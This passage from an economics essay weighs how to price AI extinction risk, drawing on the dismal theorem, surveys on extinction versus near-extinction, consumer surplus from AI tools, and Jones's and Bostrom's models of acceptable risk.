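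William Nordhaus, whose climate models Weitzman was criticising, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which do not cover a wide range of uncertain situations. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorts this and other objections into three groups. Some critics observe that an infinite price for the first unit sent to the future doesn't mean people should send everything, because the second unit is worth less and the best amount is somewhere between nothing and all they have. Millner thinks this reply fails if nobody can send consumption to the future with certainty, as is probably true of the climate. Under one common assumption about climate damage, the value of a policy is finite only if risk aversion is below 1.5, and the limit falls to 1.15 under a steeper assumption used by Weitzman.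 Jones assumes risk aversion of 2, which is above both limits. Millner is also unconvinced by critics who deny that the tails are fat.

He accepts the third objection, that the theorem treats near-zero consumption as infinitely bad. People who accept small risks of death for money do not behave as if anything were infinitely bad. In a model like Jones's, death has a fixed value, so one person can't lose more than that value unless the outcome is worse than death. Weitzman says that the potential loss has a limit, "something like the value of statistical civilization as we know it", and the reference valuation is one estimate of that limit. The dismal theorem therefore doesn't make the charge for extinction infinite, but it shows how much the charge depends on the number chosen for the worst case.

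Millner points out that even if every individual's welfare has a limit, society's may not when a planner adds up the welfare of very different people. Whether it does can depend on a tiny minority who fear ruin far more than everyone else. He prefers critical-level utilitarianism, partly because most climate models ignore changes in population and so have no sensible way to count the people a catastrophe kills.

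### Whether an unlimited charge can guide a decision

Once the charge exceeds what a developer would earn from a release, raising it further doesn't change the decision. If a release would earn $50 billion and add one in a million to the risk of extinction, the developer should cancel it at any estimate of the loss from extinction above $50 quadrillion. The person-affecting view, the total view and an infinite loss all give the same advice, provided the harm would come soon. A larger estimate changes the decision only when the added risk is very small. For an action that adds one in a million billion, the charge could be $83 or $4 million depending on the estimate, and that difference can decide whether to go ahead.

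A charge that approaches infinity still ranks choices. As the loss from extinction grows, revenue and every other benefit stop affecting the comparison, and the best action is the one with the lowest probability of extinction. This is a rule for prohibiting actions, and applying it requires knowing whether an action raises or lowers the risk.

That is often unclear for AI. Suppose a new model adds 3 in a billion to the risk of extinction through misuse and removes 2 in a billion by speeding up vaccine design. At a loss of $4 sextillion, the developer owes $4 trillion. If faster vaccine design actually removes 4 in a billion, the regulator owes the developer $4 trillion. No one can measure a probability that finely, so the bill would depend on a guess. At the reference valuation, the same error changes an $83 million charge into an $83 million refund, a difference a large company could absorb.

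Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to keep the expected loss finite. The mildest is to discount future lives only for the chance of extinction, as the Stern Review did, though the result still depends on the extinction risk centuries from now, which is unknown. Limiting each person's welfare deals with the dismal theorem, but the total can still be infinite if the number of people is unlimited. Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a threshold, but a developer could then avoid the charge by dividing a dangerous project into small enough steps. Posner doubled the loss to allow for future people but gave no reason for choosing two over any other number.

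Shulman and Thornley's limit is the amount present citizens would pay for the sake of future people, and it is the easiest limit to defend in a democracy. It keeps the charge finite because citizens have finite incomes, but it also makes the protection of future people, who cannot vote, depend on the generosity of present citizens.

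## Surveys: what people say they would pay to avoid extinction and near-extinction

Market prices don't show what present citizens would pay for the sake of future people, so it has to be measured with surveys. No published survey appears to have asked people what they would pay to avoid extinction and, separately, near-extinction, a catastrophe whose survivors could rebuild. But psychologists have asked how much worse extinction would be, and most respondents thought near-extinction would already do most of the harm. Taken literally, these answers imply a charge of at most about $133 billion for a one-in-a-million increase in extinction risk, compared with $83 billion at the reference valuation.

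### How surveys price things that no market sells

Economists use stated-preference surveys to estimate how much people value things like cleaner air or a rare bird. They describe a change and a way of paying for it, such as an extra yearly tax, then ask each person whether they would pay a particular amount, which varies from person to person. If 60 percent would pay $20, 30 percent would pay $50 and almost nobody would pay $200, the researchers can fit a curve to the answers and estimate the average amount people would pay.

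Surveys have asked people what they would pay to prevent the extinction of animal species. Pannell Discussions' *The worth of wildlife* (2019) describes a review of these surveys, which found an average willingness to pay of $572 for charismatic species and $106 for others. Many of the surveys did not tell people how likely the species was to die out without their money, so it is unclear how large a reduction in extinction risk the $572 would buy. People in poor countries also offered nearly as much as people in rich ones, which would be surprising if respondents had been thinking about their household budgets.

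The best-known weakness of the method is that answers barely rise with the size of the benefit. In the early 1990s the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

Surveys about the risk of death have the same problem. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) suggests that many of them ask about risk reductions too small to mean anything to the people answering. Suppose someone offers $50 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death and the same amount to remove a one-in-10,000 risk. The first answer implies a VSL of $50 million and a loss from extinction of $415 quadrillion, while the second implies $500,000 and $4.15 quadrillion. If people answer this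 way, a regulator could get almost any charge by choosing the size of the risk in the question.

The number of victims has a similar effect. In *Valuing life*, the psychologist Paul Slovic describes how people vigorously protect one endangered life but value the same life much less when it is one of many in a larger tragedy. He relates this to the flattening curve that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used to describe gains and losses. In 1992 they estimated that the pain of losing money grows with the amount lost raised to the power 0.88. If deaths followed the same curve, starting from $10 million for a single death, extinction would be a loss of $5.4 quadrillion, about a fifteenth of the reference valuation. Slovic calls the pattern incoherent, and a charge based on it would be strange, since a developer would pay less per life the more people it endangered.

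### Two gaps compared

Psychologists can avoid some of these problems by asking people to compare outcomes without pricing them. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 2,507 members of the public and students in Britain and the United States to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 percent. They adapted the comparison from Parfit, replacing his "peace" with "no catastrophe" because "peace" has pleasant associations, and lowering his 99 percent to 80 to make recovery more plausible.

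People first ranked the three outcomes. Most put no catastrophe first and extinction last, and those who did then said which difference was greater, the one between nobody dying and 80 percent dying or the one between 80 percent and everyone dying. The table gives the share who chose the second difference, which means that they found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
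|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity, if it survives, reaches a very long and near-perfect future | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and sterility versions suggest that people focus on the victims. When only animals die, or nobody does, more people think about what the species loses, although the sterility result in the American sample could be due to chance. Among the Oxford students who ranked the outcomes as expected, 37 percent found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version and 77 percent did in the version with the near-perfect future. Among people who already considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, the figures were 86 and 95 percent.

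The percentages leave out respondents who ranked the outcomes differently. These respondents made up 17 percent of the British group that saw the plain version and 34 percent of the Oxford students. Some may have misread the question, but others may think a world without people is not the worst outcome. Counting them all as not finding extinction uniquely bad lowers the plain-version figures to 19 percent in Britain and 16 percent in the United States.

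### What the majority's answer implies for the charge

Call the loss from extinction E and the loss from near-extinction N. Someone who thinks the gap between nobody and 80 percent is the greater one believes that N is greater than E − N, and therefore:

**E < 2 × N**

If near-extinction costs 80 percent of the reference valuation, N is $66 quadrillion and E is less than $133 quadrillion, so the charge for a one-in-a-million increase in extinction risk is below $133 billion. The loss of humanity's future, beyond the deaths themselves, is then worth at most $50 quadrillion. The value of people born later is within that limit at a 3 percent discount rate, which puts it at $21 quadrillion, but undiscounted totals are far above it.

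The survey doesn't show where in this range the majority would put the loss, and it sets no upper limit on the minority's valuation. Both matter because cost-benefit analysis adds up amounts of money rather than counting votes. Suppose 77 percent of people value avoiding extinction at the reference figure and the other 23 percent value it at ten times as much. The average is then about three times the reference figure, and the loss is $255 quadrillion. People in the minority could afford to pay that much, since each would be offering $100 instead of $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk.

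The majority's answer also implies that a regulator should charge for near-extinction risk. If E is less than 2 × N, near-extinction is more than half as bad as extinction, so the charge for it should be more than half as large. A developer whose model adds a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic that kills 80 percent of people would owe $66 billion. If the charge for the same added risk of extinction were Matheny's undiscounted $4 quadrillion, the near-extinction charge would be only about 1/60,000 as large, and a regulator might not think it worth collecting.

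### Parfit's reply

Parfit expected most people to answer this way and thought they were wrong. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he argued that the gap between 99 and 100 percent is much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion, so human history so far could be a tiny fraction of the whole. Part of his case rests on the total view, but he also argued that extinction would end the arts, the sciences and progress towards a just world, which people can value without wanting as many happy people as possible.

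Philosophers who agree with him arrive at enormous numbers. Schubert and colleagues quote Nick Bostrom's estimate of at least 10^16 future lives of normal length, which he calls conservative. This estimate is a tenth of Kent's figure, but it still makes the charge more than a million times the reference charge.

The survey gives this side some support. A short reminder about the long term doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, so many people had probably not thought about the future until reminded. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to agree with Parfit. Answers that leave out the long-term future, the main consideration on one side, are a poor guide to what people would think after reflection.

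But the reminder also hinted at which consideration the researchers thought important, and sympathy for the victims is not obviously a mistake that needs correcting. Even with the reminder, the British split evenly and most Americans were unpersuaded. Large majorities appeared only when respondents were told that the future would have no war, crime or sadness. In an earlier part of the study, 183 Americans expected the future to be about as good as the present, giving an average of 4.5 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change. The 77 percent therefore shows how people would value a future that few of them expect.

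People do seem to value the survival of the species in its own right. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, found that people prefer a longer future with fewer people alive at a time, such as 1 million people for 300,000 years, to a shorter and more crowded one. This value would add a fixed sum to the loss from extinction but not to the loss from near-extinction. The sum would have to fit within the same $50 quadrillion to be consistent with the majority's answers to the plain question.

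### Priorities and shares of income

The closest survey evidence to a willingness-to-pay estimate comes from Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They ran five studies with 2,147 people, 143 in China and the rest in the United States. Between 66 and 70 percent of those asked said that extinction within the next century would be bad, and fewer than 10 percent said it would be good. The median American respondent put the probability at 5 percent and the median Chinese respondent at 15 percent, but this difference could be due to chance.

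The researchers asked 185 of the Americans what share of global income the world spends on reducing extinction risk, and what share it should spend. The median answers were 2 percent for what it spends and 11 percent for what it should spend. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so 11 percent is about $13 trillion. A 5 percent risk over a century is roughly 0.05 percent a year, or 4.3 million expected deaths a year. If the money removed the whole risk, that would be about $3 million per life saved. If people expected it to remove a third of the risk, the figure would be about $9 million, close to the reference value.

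This match is probably a coincidence. The question was about what the world should spend, not what respondents would pay themselves. Respondents also greatly overestimated current spending. Their figure of 2 percent of global income is about $2.4 trillion, while the estimate cited earlier put worldwide spending on AI's existential risk at a little over $100 million in 2024. Perhaps they meant that the world should spend five or six times as much as it does now. For AI, that would be around $550 million a year, or about 0.004 percent of $13 trillion.

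The answers also change when people have to choose between causes. When the same 185 people considered extinction on its own, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Opinions varied more about extinction than about any other issue.

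Coleman and colleagues then asked how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to be the top priority. The median answer was 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5 percent, compared with 20 percent for the other half.

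Both figures show how weakly people respond to scale. A 0.012 percent chance of extinction carries as many expected deaths as the certain destruction of that city. Anyone who would give top priority to preventing the certain loss of a city should therefore do the same for extinction at about that probability, unless they think each death matters less when many people die. The lower threshold didn't change how people ranked extinction against other issues. Training people for 10 to 15 minutes to multiply probabilities by outcomes didn't change the ranking either, but it lowered the median estimate of the risk from 12 percent to 5 percent.

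### Surveys about money, taxes and AI

Other recent surveys ask whether people support protective measures without asking what they would pay for them. Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, in *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks*, report that 66 percent of more than 1,000 New Zealanders wanted the government to make specific plans for catastrophes such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and 60 percent wanted a dedicated agency. In a 2023 Pew poll that Chevalier cites, 60 percent of American adults called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA. NASA's planetary defence budget is about $300 million a year, or less than a dollar per American.

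Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) gave 1,000 adults seven policies to choose from in July. A tax on AI companies and data centres to pay a dividend to all Americans was the most popular, at 39.9 percent, while 8.7 percent wanted policymakers to do nothing. People may like the dividend without thinking about danger, so the result is better evidence that voters would tolerate such a tax than that they put a monetary value on the risk.

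Talking about extinction may reduce support for action on AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people, and existential risk performed worst of all the AI themes. Audiences differ a great deal, however. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median probability of 70 percent that advanced AI would cause an existential catastrophe, among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after a March 2026 Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They had chosen to attend, so the figure is little guide to the views of the general public.

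Laboratory experiments ask people how much money they would pay, but to avoid disasters smaller than extinction. Manghi and Di Cagno (2026), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, asked people what they would pay to reduce a small chance of a catastrophic financial loss. People offered less when the loss would fall on everyone than when it would fall on them alone, even though their own loss and its probability were the same. The losses were hypothetical. If the effect carries over to extinction, which everyone shares, surveys about extinction would understate what people would pay for the same cut in a risk they faced alone. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, "extinction" means that a player loses the whole bonus accumulated over a game of up to 100 rounds.

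A survey that priced extinction and near-extinction separately would have to detect small differences. At $10 million per life, removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth $10 to each person. Removing the same risk of a catastrophe that kills 80 percent is worth $8, because each person has a one-in-five chance of surviving it. The survey could not detect a $2 difference if answers were as erratic as those about birds. For a risk of one basis point (one in 10,000), the amounts are $1,000 and $800, which people might take more seriously, and any value they placed on the future would make the gap larger than $200. Coleman and colleagues list a comparison with non-extinction catastrophes as work still to do. A project at the Oregon Research Institute (ORI), funded by the US National Science Foundation until April 2028, will ask Americans how they weigh action on extinction against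 other global problems. ORI's *The End of the World* calls the project the first systematic study of the subject.

### The pill experiment

In another experiment, in February 1998, members of a French research centre in quantitative economics received an e-mail asking them to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them deadly. Anyone who swallowed one and survived would receive a million francs. Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011), in *Valuing life*, convert this to $220,000, but at the exchange rate they quote it was closer to $170,000. Of the 64 people who replied, 33 refused the offer and 31 accepted.

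At a VSL of $10 million, a one-in-a-billion risk of death is worth one cent. Someone who refuses $220,000 to accept that risk appears to value their life at more than $220 trillion, almost twice the world's yearly output. If the same share of humanity as of respondents would refuse, and the refusals were treated as prices, adding one in a billion to the risk of extinction would cost at least $940 trillion, compared with $83 million under the reference valuation.

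Half of these economists wanted more than $220,000 to accept a risk so minute that Posner would have expected them to ignore it. Misunderstanding the odds is unlikely to explain this, since 84 percent had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics.

The same people surely accept larger risks for much less. Driving 130 metres on American roads carries roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of death. When Chanel and Chichilnisky repeated the question in 2009, one person who had refused in 1998 accepted, explaining that they took much bigger risks every day without such a reward. But of the 57 people who answered both times, 12 switched from yes to no and three from no to yes. Nine of the 15 who switched had had children in between. In the whole 2009 sample, 77 of 120 refused.

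People lose nothing by refusing an imaginary offer, and they may dislike the idea of gambling with their lives for money whatever the odds. They may also distrust a stranger who offers a fortune for swallowing a pill. Chanel and Chichilnisky may be right to argue that colleagues had no reason to answer carelessly, but a sincere answer to an e-mail can still differ from what someone would do if the money were real. Wage studies have the advantage that workers really take the risk.

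Extreme risk aversion might also explain the refusals. Blasco and Chichilnisky (2016), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, found a utility curve for money under which someone could refuse the pill while valuing their life at only a few million dollars. They tested a similar curve on a coin toss that pays either $100 or $200 and got a sensible value of $149.98. But by the same curve, a coin toss that pays a billion dollars or nothing is worth only about $69,000, so their test was too easy.

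Some people said they would refuse however many harmless pills surrounded the deadly one, and no curve can explain that, because at some point the risk becomes small enough for the prize to outweigh it. Chichilnisky proposes a rule that always gives some weight to the worst thing that could happen:

**value of a gamble = w × average outcome + (1 − w) × worst outcome**

If a life is worth $3 million and the prize is $220,000, the average outcome of the gamble is worth almost exactly $3.22 million, and the worst is death with the $220,000 prize. The gamble is worth more than staying alive without the prize only if w, the weight on the average outcome, is above about 0.927. Anyone who gives the worst outcome more than about 7 percent of the weight will therefore refuse, however small the chance of death.

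This describes the refusers well but would work badly as the basis for a Pigouvian charge, because the second term does not shrink with the probability. If a regulator gave 10 percent of the weight to the worst outcome and valued extinction at $83 quadrillion, a developer would owe at least $8.3 quadrillion for adding any risk at all. Cutting the added risk from one in a million to one in a billion would save the developer only about $75 billion, less than a thousandth of a percent of the bill, leaving it almost no reason to make its model safer.

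## Growth, cures and consumer surplus: benefits that revenue leaves out

A company that cannot pay its charge out of revenue may still be doing more good than harm. Revenue is only what customers pay, but customers usually gain more than that, and people who never deal with the company can gain too. If the total benefit exceeds the expected harm, society is better off with the project, even if the charge would bankrupt the developer.

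Consumer surplus is the value that buyers get beyond the price they pay. Someone who would pay $100 a month for a chatbot that costs $20 has a surplus of $80. Other benefits reach people who buy nothing, as when rivals copy a new technique or scientists build on it for free. If AI speeds up research in general, incomes grow faster almost everywhere, and if some of that research is medical, people live longer.

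### How much innovators keep

William Nordhaus estimates that American innovators have kept only about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from their innovations since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, an NBER summary of his work. They capture about 7 percent at first, and competition then erodes their share. At 2.2 percent, a company that earns an extra $1 billion from an invention has created about $45 billion of total benefits. The 2.2 percent figure is an average over nearly the whole private economy, so it may not fit a handful of AI developers.

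The consumer surplus from generative AI has been measured directly. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users in March whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The average user would need $124.50, but the median user only $11.48. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. This figure is already net of subscription fees, since anyone who gave up the tools would also stop paying for them.

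The team has repeated the survey, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the surplus at $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. All the growth since March came from new users, because the average valuation fell slightly. For 2024, Collis compared a surplus of $97 billion with about $7 billion of American revenue and concluded that users received 93 percent of the gains. That share has probably fallen, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone now take in about $118 billion a year, although this includes sales to businesses and to other countries.

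These totals depend heavily on a few people with very high valuations. About 12 percent of users refused even $500, and the researchers capped every valuation at that amount. They call this conservative, but their fitted curve has such a long tail that the average would be infinite without a cap. On the same curve, lowering the cap to $200 gives an average of about $65 and a total of $90 billion, while raising it to $1,000 gives an average of about $200 and a total of $280 billion. The answers are also hypothetical, like those in the pill experiment.

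Even a surplus of $183 billion would cover the charge on an added extinction risk of only 2.2 in a million a year. That figure compares American benefits with deaths worldwide. If the charge counted only American lives, at $10 million each, the same surplus would cover an added risk of about 55 in a million a year.

### Why consumer surplus does not lower the rate

Subtracting consumer surplus from the charge would be a mistake, because buyers already weigh their own gains when they decide whether to buy.

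Suppose a chatbot subscription costs $20 to supply, sells for $20, and does $30 of expected harm to outsiders. Anna values it at $100 and Ben at $40. A $30 charge raises the price to $50, so Anna still subscribes and Ben stops. This is the right result, because Ben gained only $20 from a subscription that did $30 of expected harm to others. Before the charge, the average surplus of the two was $50. A regulator who subtracted that average from the $30 of harm would set the charge at zero, Ben would keep his subscription, and society would lose an expected $10 on it.

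Benefits to outsiders are different because the buyer and seller don't take them into account, so Pigou's argument calls for a subsidy equal to the benefit. If a single act causes both the harm and the benefit, the regulator can combine the charge and the subsidy. For example, a developer whose release does $83 billion of expected harm and gives outsiders $20 billion of useful knowledge would owe $63 billion. If the harm comes from training a model and the benefit comes from publishing the research, it is better to keep the charge and the subsidy separate. If a developer got the discount for training alone, the discount would give it no reason to publish.

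### The all-or-nothing problem

This reasoning works when a developer can adjust its activity a little at a time, for instance by selling fewer subscriptions, but it can fail when the choice is whether to train a model at all. The French engineer Jules Dupuit described the same problem for bridges in 1844. A bridge can be worth building even if no toll would cover its cost, because many people who cross would have paid more than the toll.

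Suppose a new model would bring in $50 billion of revenue and add one in a million to the probability of extinction, so that the charge is $83 billion. Suppose its total value to society is $200 billion, including the $50 billion that customers pay. Leaving aside the cost of building it, society would gain $117 billion from the model, but the developer would lose $33 billion and so would cancel it. The table varies only the added risk.

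| Added risk, per million | Charge | Developer's revenue minus charge | Social value minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $41.5 billion | +$8.5 billion | +$158.5 billion |
| 1 | $83 billion | −$33 billion | +$117 billion |
| 2 | $166 billion | −$116 billion | +$34 billion |
| 2.4 | $199 billion | −$149 billion | +$1 billion |
| 3 | $249 billion | −$199 billion | −$49 billion |
| 10 | $830 billion | −$780 billion | −$630 billion |

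The charge leads to the wrong decision only when the risk is between 0.6 in a million, the developer's break-even point, and 2.4 in a million. In that range, the developer cancels a model that would benefit society. Otherwise, the developer's decision is also the better one for society. If the model also cost $30 billion to build, the range would run from about 0.24 to 2 in a million.

The range spans a factor of about four because the model's value is four times its revenue. That is narrow compared with the uncertainty about the risk itself. If a developer captured only 2.2 percent of the value, the range would span a factor of 45, and revenue of $50 billion would correspond to $2.3 trillion of benefits. Those benefits would justify up to 27 in a million of added risk, but not one basis point, where the charge is $8.3 trillion.

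A fixed rebate could rescue a worthwhile project. If the government gave the developer in the example $40 billion towards its bill, the developer would pay $43 billion and go ahead with $7 billion to spare. It would still save $41.5 billion by halving the risk, because the rebate doesn't depend on the risk. But the government would have to estimate the model's value before anyone had used it, and the developer would have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

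A developer could also raise its prices. Three-quarters of the users Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed had no paid subscription, so companies could probably collect much more revenue than they do now. A company that could charge each customer exactly what the product was worth to them would capture the whole surplus, and the all-or-nothing problem would remain only for benefits to outsiders.

The benefit of one more model is also smaller than the benefit of AI as a whole. The survey asked people to give up every AI tool, and it found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. If one of the three disappeared, most of its users would probably switch and lose little. A developer that argues for a lower charge because a rival would have taken the same risk also has to exclude the benefits that the rival would have provided.

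### Jones on growth and extinction

The surplus from chatbots could never cover the charge on a large risk, but the gains from faster growth might. If AI permanently raised world output by 1 percent, the gain would be $1.2 trillion a year, with a present value of about $40 trillion at a 3 percent discount rate. That equals the charge on nearly five basis points of extinction risk.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, calculated how much risk would be worth taking for much faster growth. In his simplest model, society can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a fixed risk of extinction. The best policy is to keep going until:

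**value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk**

Jones values a year of life at $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000, so the left side starts at about 6. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the right side is 10. The left side rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion.

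With a risk aversion of 1, the left side rises slowly and reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, so society runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, consumption has to rise by only 57 percent, so society stops after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the right side is 5 and society should never start running the AI. This result is sensitive to the consumption figure. Jones's later paper on safety spending puts consumption at $56,000, which makes the left side about 4.5. With a risk aversion of 1, society would then run the AI for about five years and accept a total risk of nearly 10 percent.

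The model also assumes that growth stops when the AI does. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* (2024) adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year afterwards. With risk aversion close to 1, this cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. With risk aversion of 2 or more, an AI that brings 10 percent growth at a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent is no longer worth starting.

Jones's second model more closely matches the decision whether to build AI. AI brings a single risk of extinction at the start, and if humanity survives, consumption grows at 10 percent a year forever instead of 2 percent. The table shows the largest risk a planner would accept. In the columns headed "infinite consumption", AI immediately makes everyone infinitely rich. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

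| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The row for a risk aversion of 2 is easy to check. A year of life is worth 7 − 1/c in the model's units, where c is consumption relative to today's. The planner adds up all future years, discounted at 2 percent a year (1 percent for impatience and 1 percent for the chance of dying). The total is 325 at ordinary growth and about 342 at 10 percent growth. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival times 342 exceeds 325, so the highest acceptable extinction risk is 4.9 percent. Infinite consumption raises the total only to 350, because a year can never be worth more than 7.

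Jones's limits fall less steeply with risk aversion than those in *The Economics of p(doom)*, because he fixes the value of a year of life today at the same multiple of consumption in every case. Risk aversion then affects only how fast that value rises.

The limits also depend on income. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would accept a 10 percent risk for the same growth, about twice the American's limit, because extra money benefits them more. A planner who applied American preferences to everyone would therefore refuse some gambles that poorer people might want to take.

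This growth would come from the whole industry over many years, so it should be compared with the industry's total risk. If 1,000 model releases shared a 4.9 percent risk limit equally, each could add a risk of 49 in a million. That is about 80 times OpenAI's break-even risk, and the charge on each release would be about $4 trillion. But the 10 percent growth is an assumption. Jones calls it extraordinarily rapid and adopts it to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

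### Why longer lives change the answer

Extra income does little for people who are already rich, but extra years of life keep their value. Halving the death rate lowers the planner's discount rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which raises the total value of infinite consumption from 350 to 467. Even with no extra growth, the planner would then accept an extinction risk of about 26 percent. Cutting the death rate by only a tenth, together with 10 percent growth, raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 9.7 percent.

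Jones's planner counts future people as well as present ones, but these figures would be the same for one selfish person who discounts the future by 1 percent a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of dying.

Without medical progress, a more patient planner who counts future people is more cautious, because they give more weight to the future that extinction would destroy. With a risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, greater patience lowers the limit from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. Halving the death rate, however, raises the limit to 91 percent. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and a patient planner puts an enormous value on that growth. He also gives a less extreme example with a constant number of births each year and no discounting. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population, which would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

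The medical benefit one model would need to match the charge is fairly small. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction means 8,300 expected deaths, and roughly 170,000 people die every day. If every death counted equally, a model would offset this expected harm by preventing 8,300 deaths that would otherwise have happened. If most of those saved were old and gained ten years instead of 40, it would have to prevent about 33,000. A regulator should give credit only for cures that reach people free or below cost, since patients who pay the full price are ordinary customers.

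### Bostrom's case for launching soon

Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives is a standard argument for giving up almost anything to avoid extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead considers only people alive now and asks when they should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares developing it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", because everyone now alive will eventually die without it.

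He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. The yearly chance of death would then be about 1 in 1,400, which implies a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability p of killing everyone, life expectancy rises when:

**(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any p below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Discounting also lowers the 97 percent limit, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At Bostrom's middle rate of 3 percent a year, it falls to about 44 percent.

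Bostrom also considers delaying the launch while researchers make the technology safer, since the choice is rarely between launching now and never launching. If the risk falls by a tenth of its level each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20 percent and 9.4 years when it starts at 50 percent. He then assumes that safety improves faster once researchers can study the finished system, and usually finds that a pause of months or a few years at that point is best. He therefore favors reaching that stage quickly and then deploying slowly, or being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as moving development to less careful countries or turning into a permanent ban.

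### Objections to Bostrom's argument

The 97 percent figure is less persuasive if the probability p is read as the expected share of people who die, as Bostrom notes it can be. The simple formula would then justify killing 97 percent of humanity for certain if the rest could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. Bostrom presents the formula only as a test of whether life expectancy rises, and he goes on to models in which extra years are worth less to people who already have many.

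In the comments on a forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argued that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. If ten generations had each accepted a 20 percent risk, humanity would have had about an 11 percent chance of surviving them all. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to counting all possible future people equally. The reader answered that politicians would still regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, even if everyone alive were happy until they died.

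The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom also argues in *Full speed ahead!* that people care about more than their own health and lifespan. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

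The refusals in the pill experiment suggest that he is right about how people would answer, though not necessarily about what they would actually choose. The point about consent is stronger, because a developer that imposes a risk on 8.3 billion people cannot justify doing so by calculating that they ought to want it, just as a surgeon cannot operate on a patient who has refused.

### What a delay costs

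A delay forgoes the benefits of AI for a time, whereas extinction ends them for good. How long to wait therefore depends on how much people lose in each year of waiting. Bostrom's basic model, without discounting, reduces to a rule for the level of risk at which to launch:

**launch risk = (death rate before − death rate after) ÷ (death rate before + yearly rate of safety progress)**

A risk that falls by a tenth each year falls at a continuous rate of 10.5 percent a year. Bostrom's death rate is 2.5 percent a year before launch and 0.07 percent a year after it. Under the rule, launch comes when the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent, which takes about eight months from a starting risk of 20 percent.

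The 2.5 percent is too high for a short delay. It matches an average of 40 more years of life only if deaths are spread evenly over time, but most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. The table shows how much this changes the answer. The bottom row is for the total view, on the assumption that the only downside of waiting is the chance of extinction from other causes, which a successful launch would remove. It uses the 0.19 percent a year implied by the estimates in Shulman and Thornley, although that figure includes the risk from AI itself.

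| Yearly loss from waiting | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, Bostrom's death rate | 18.6% | 8 months |
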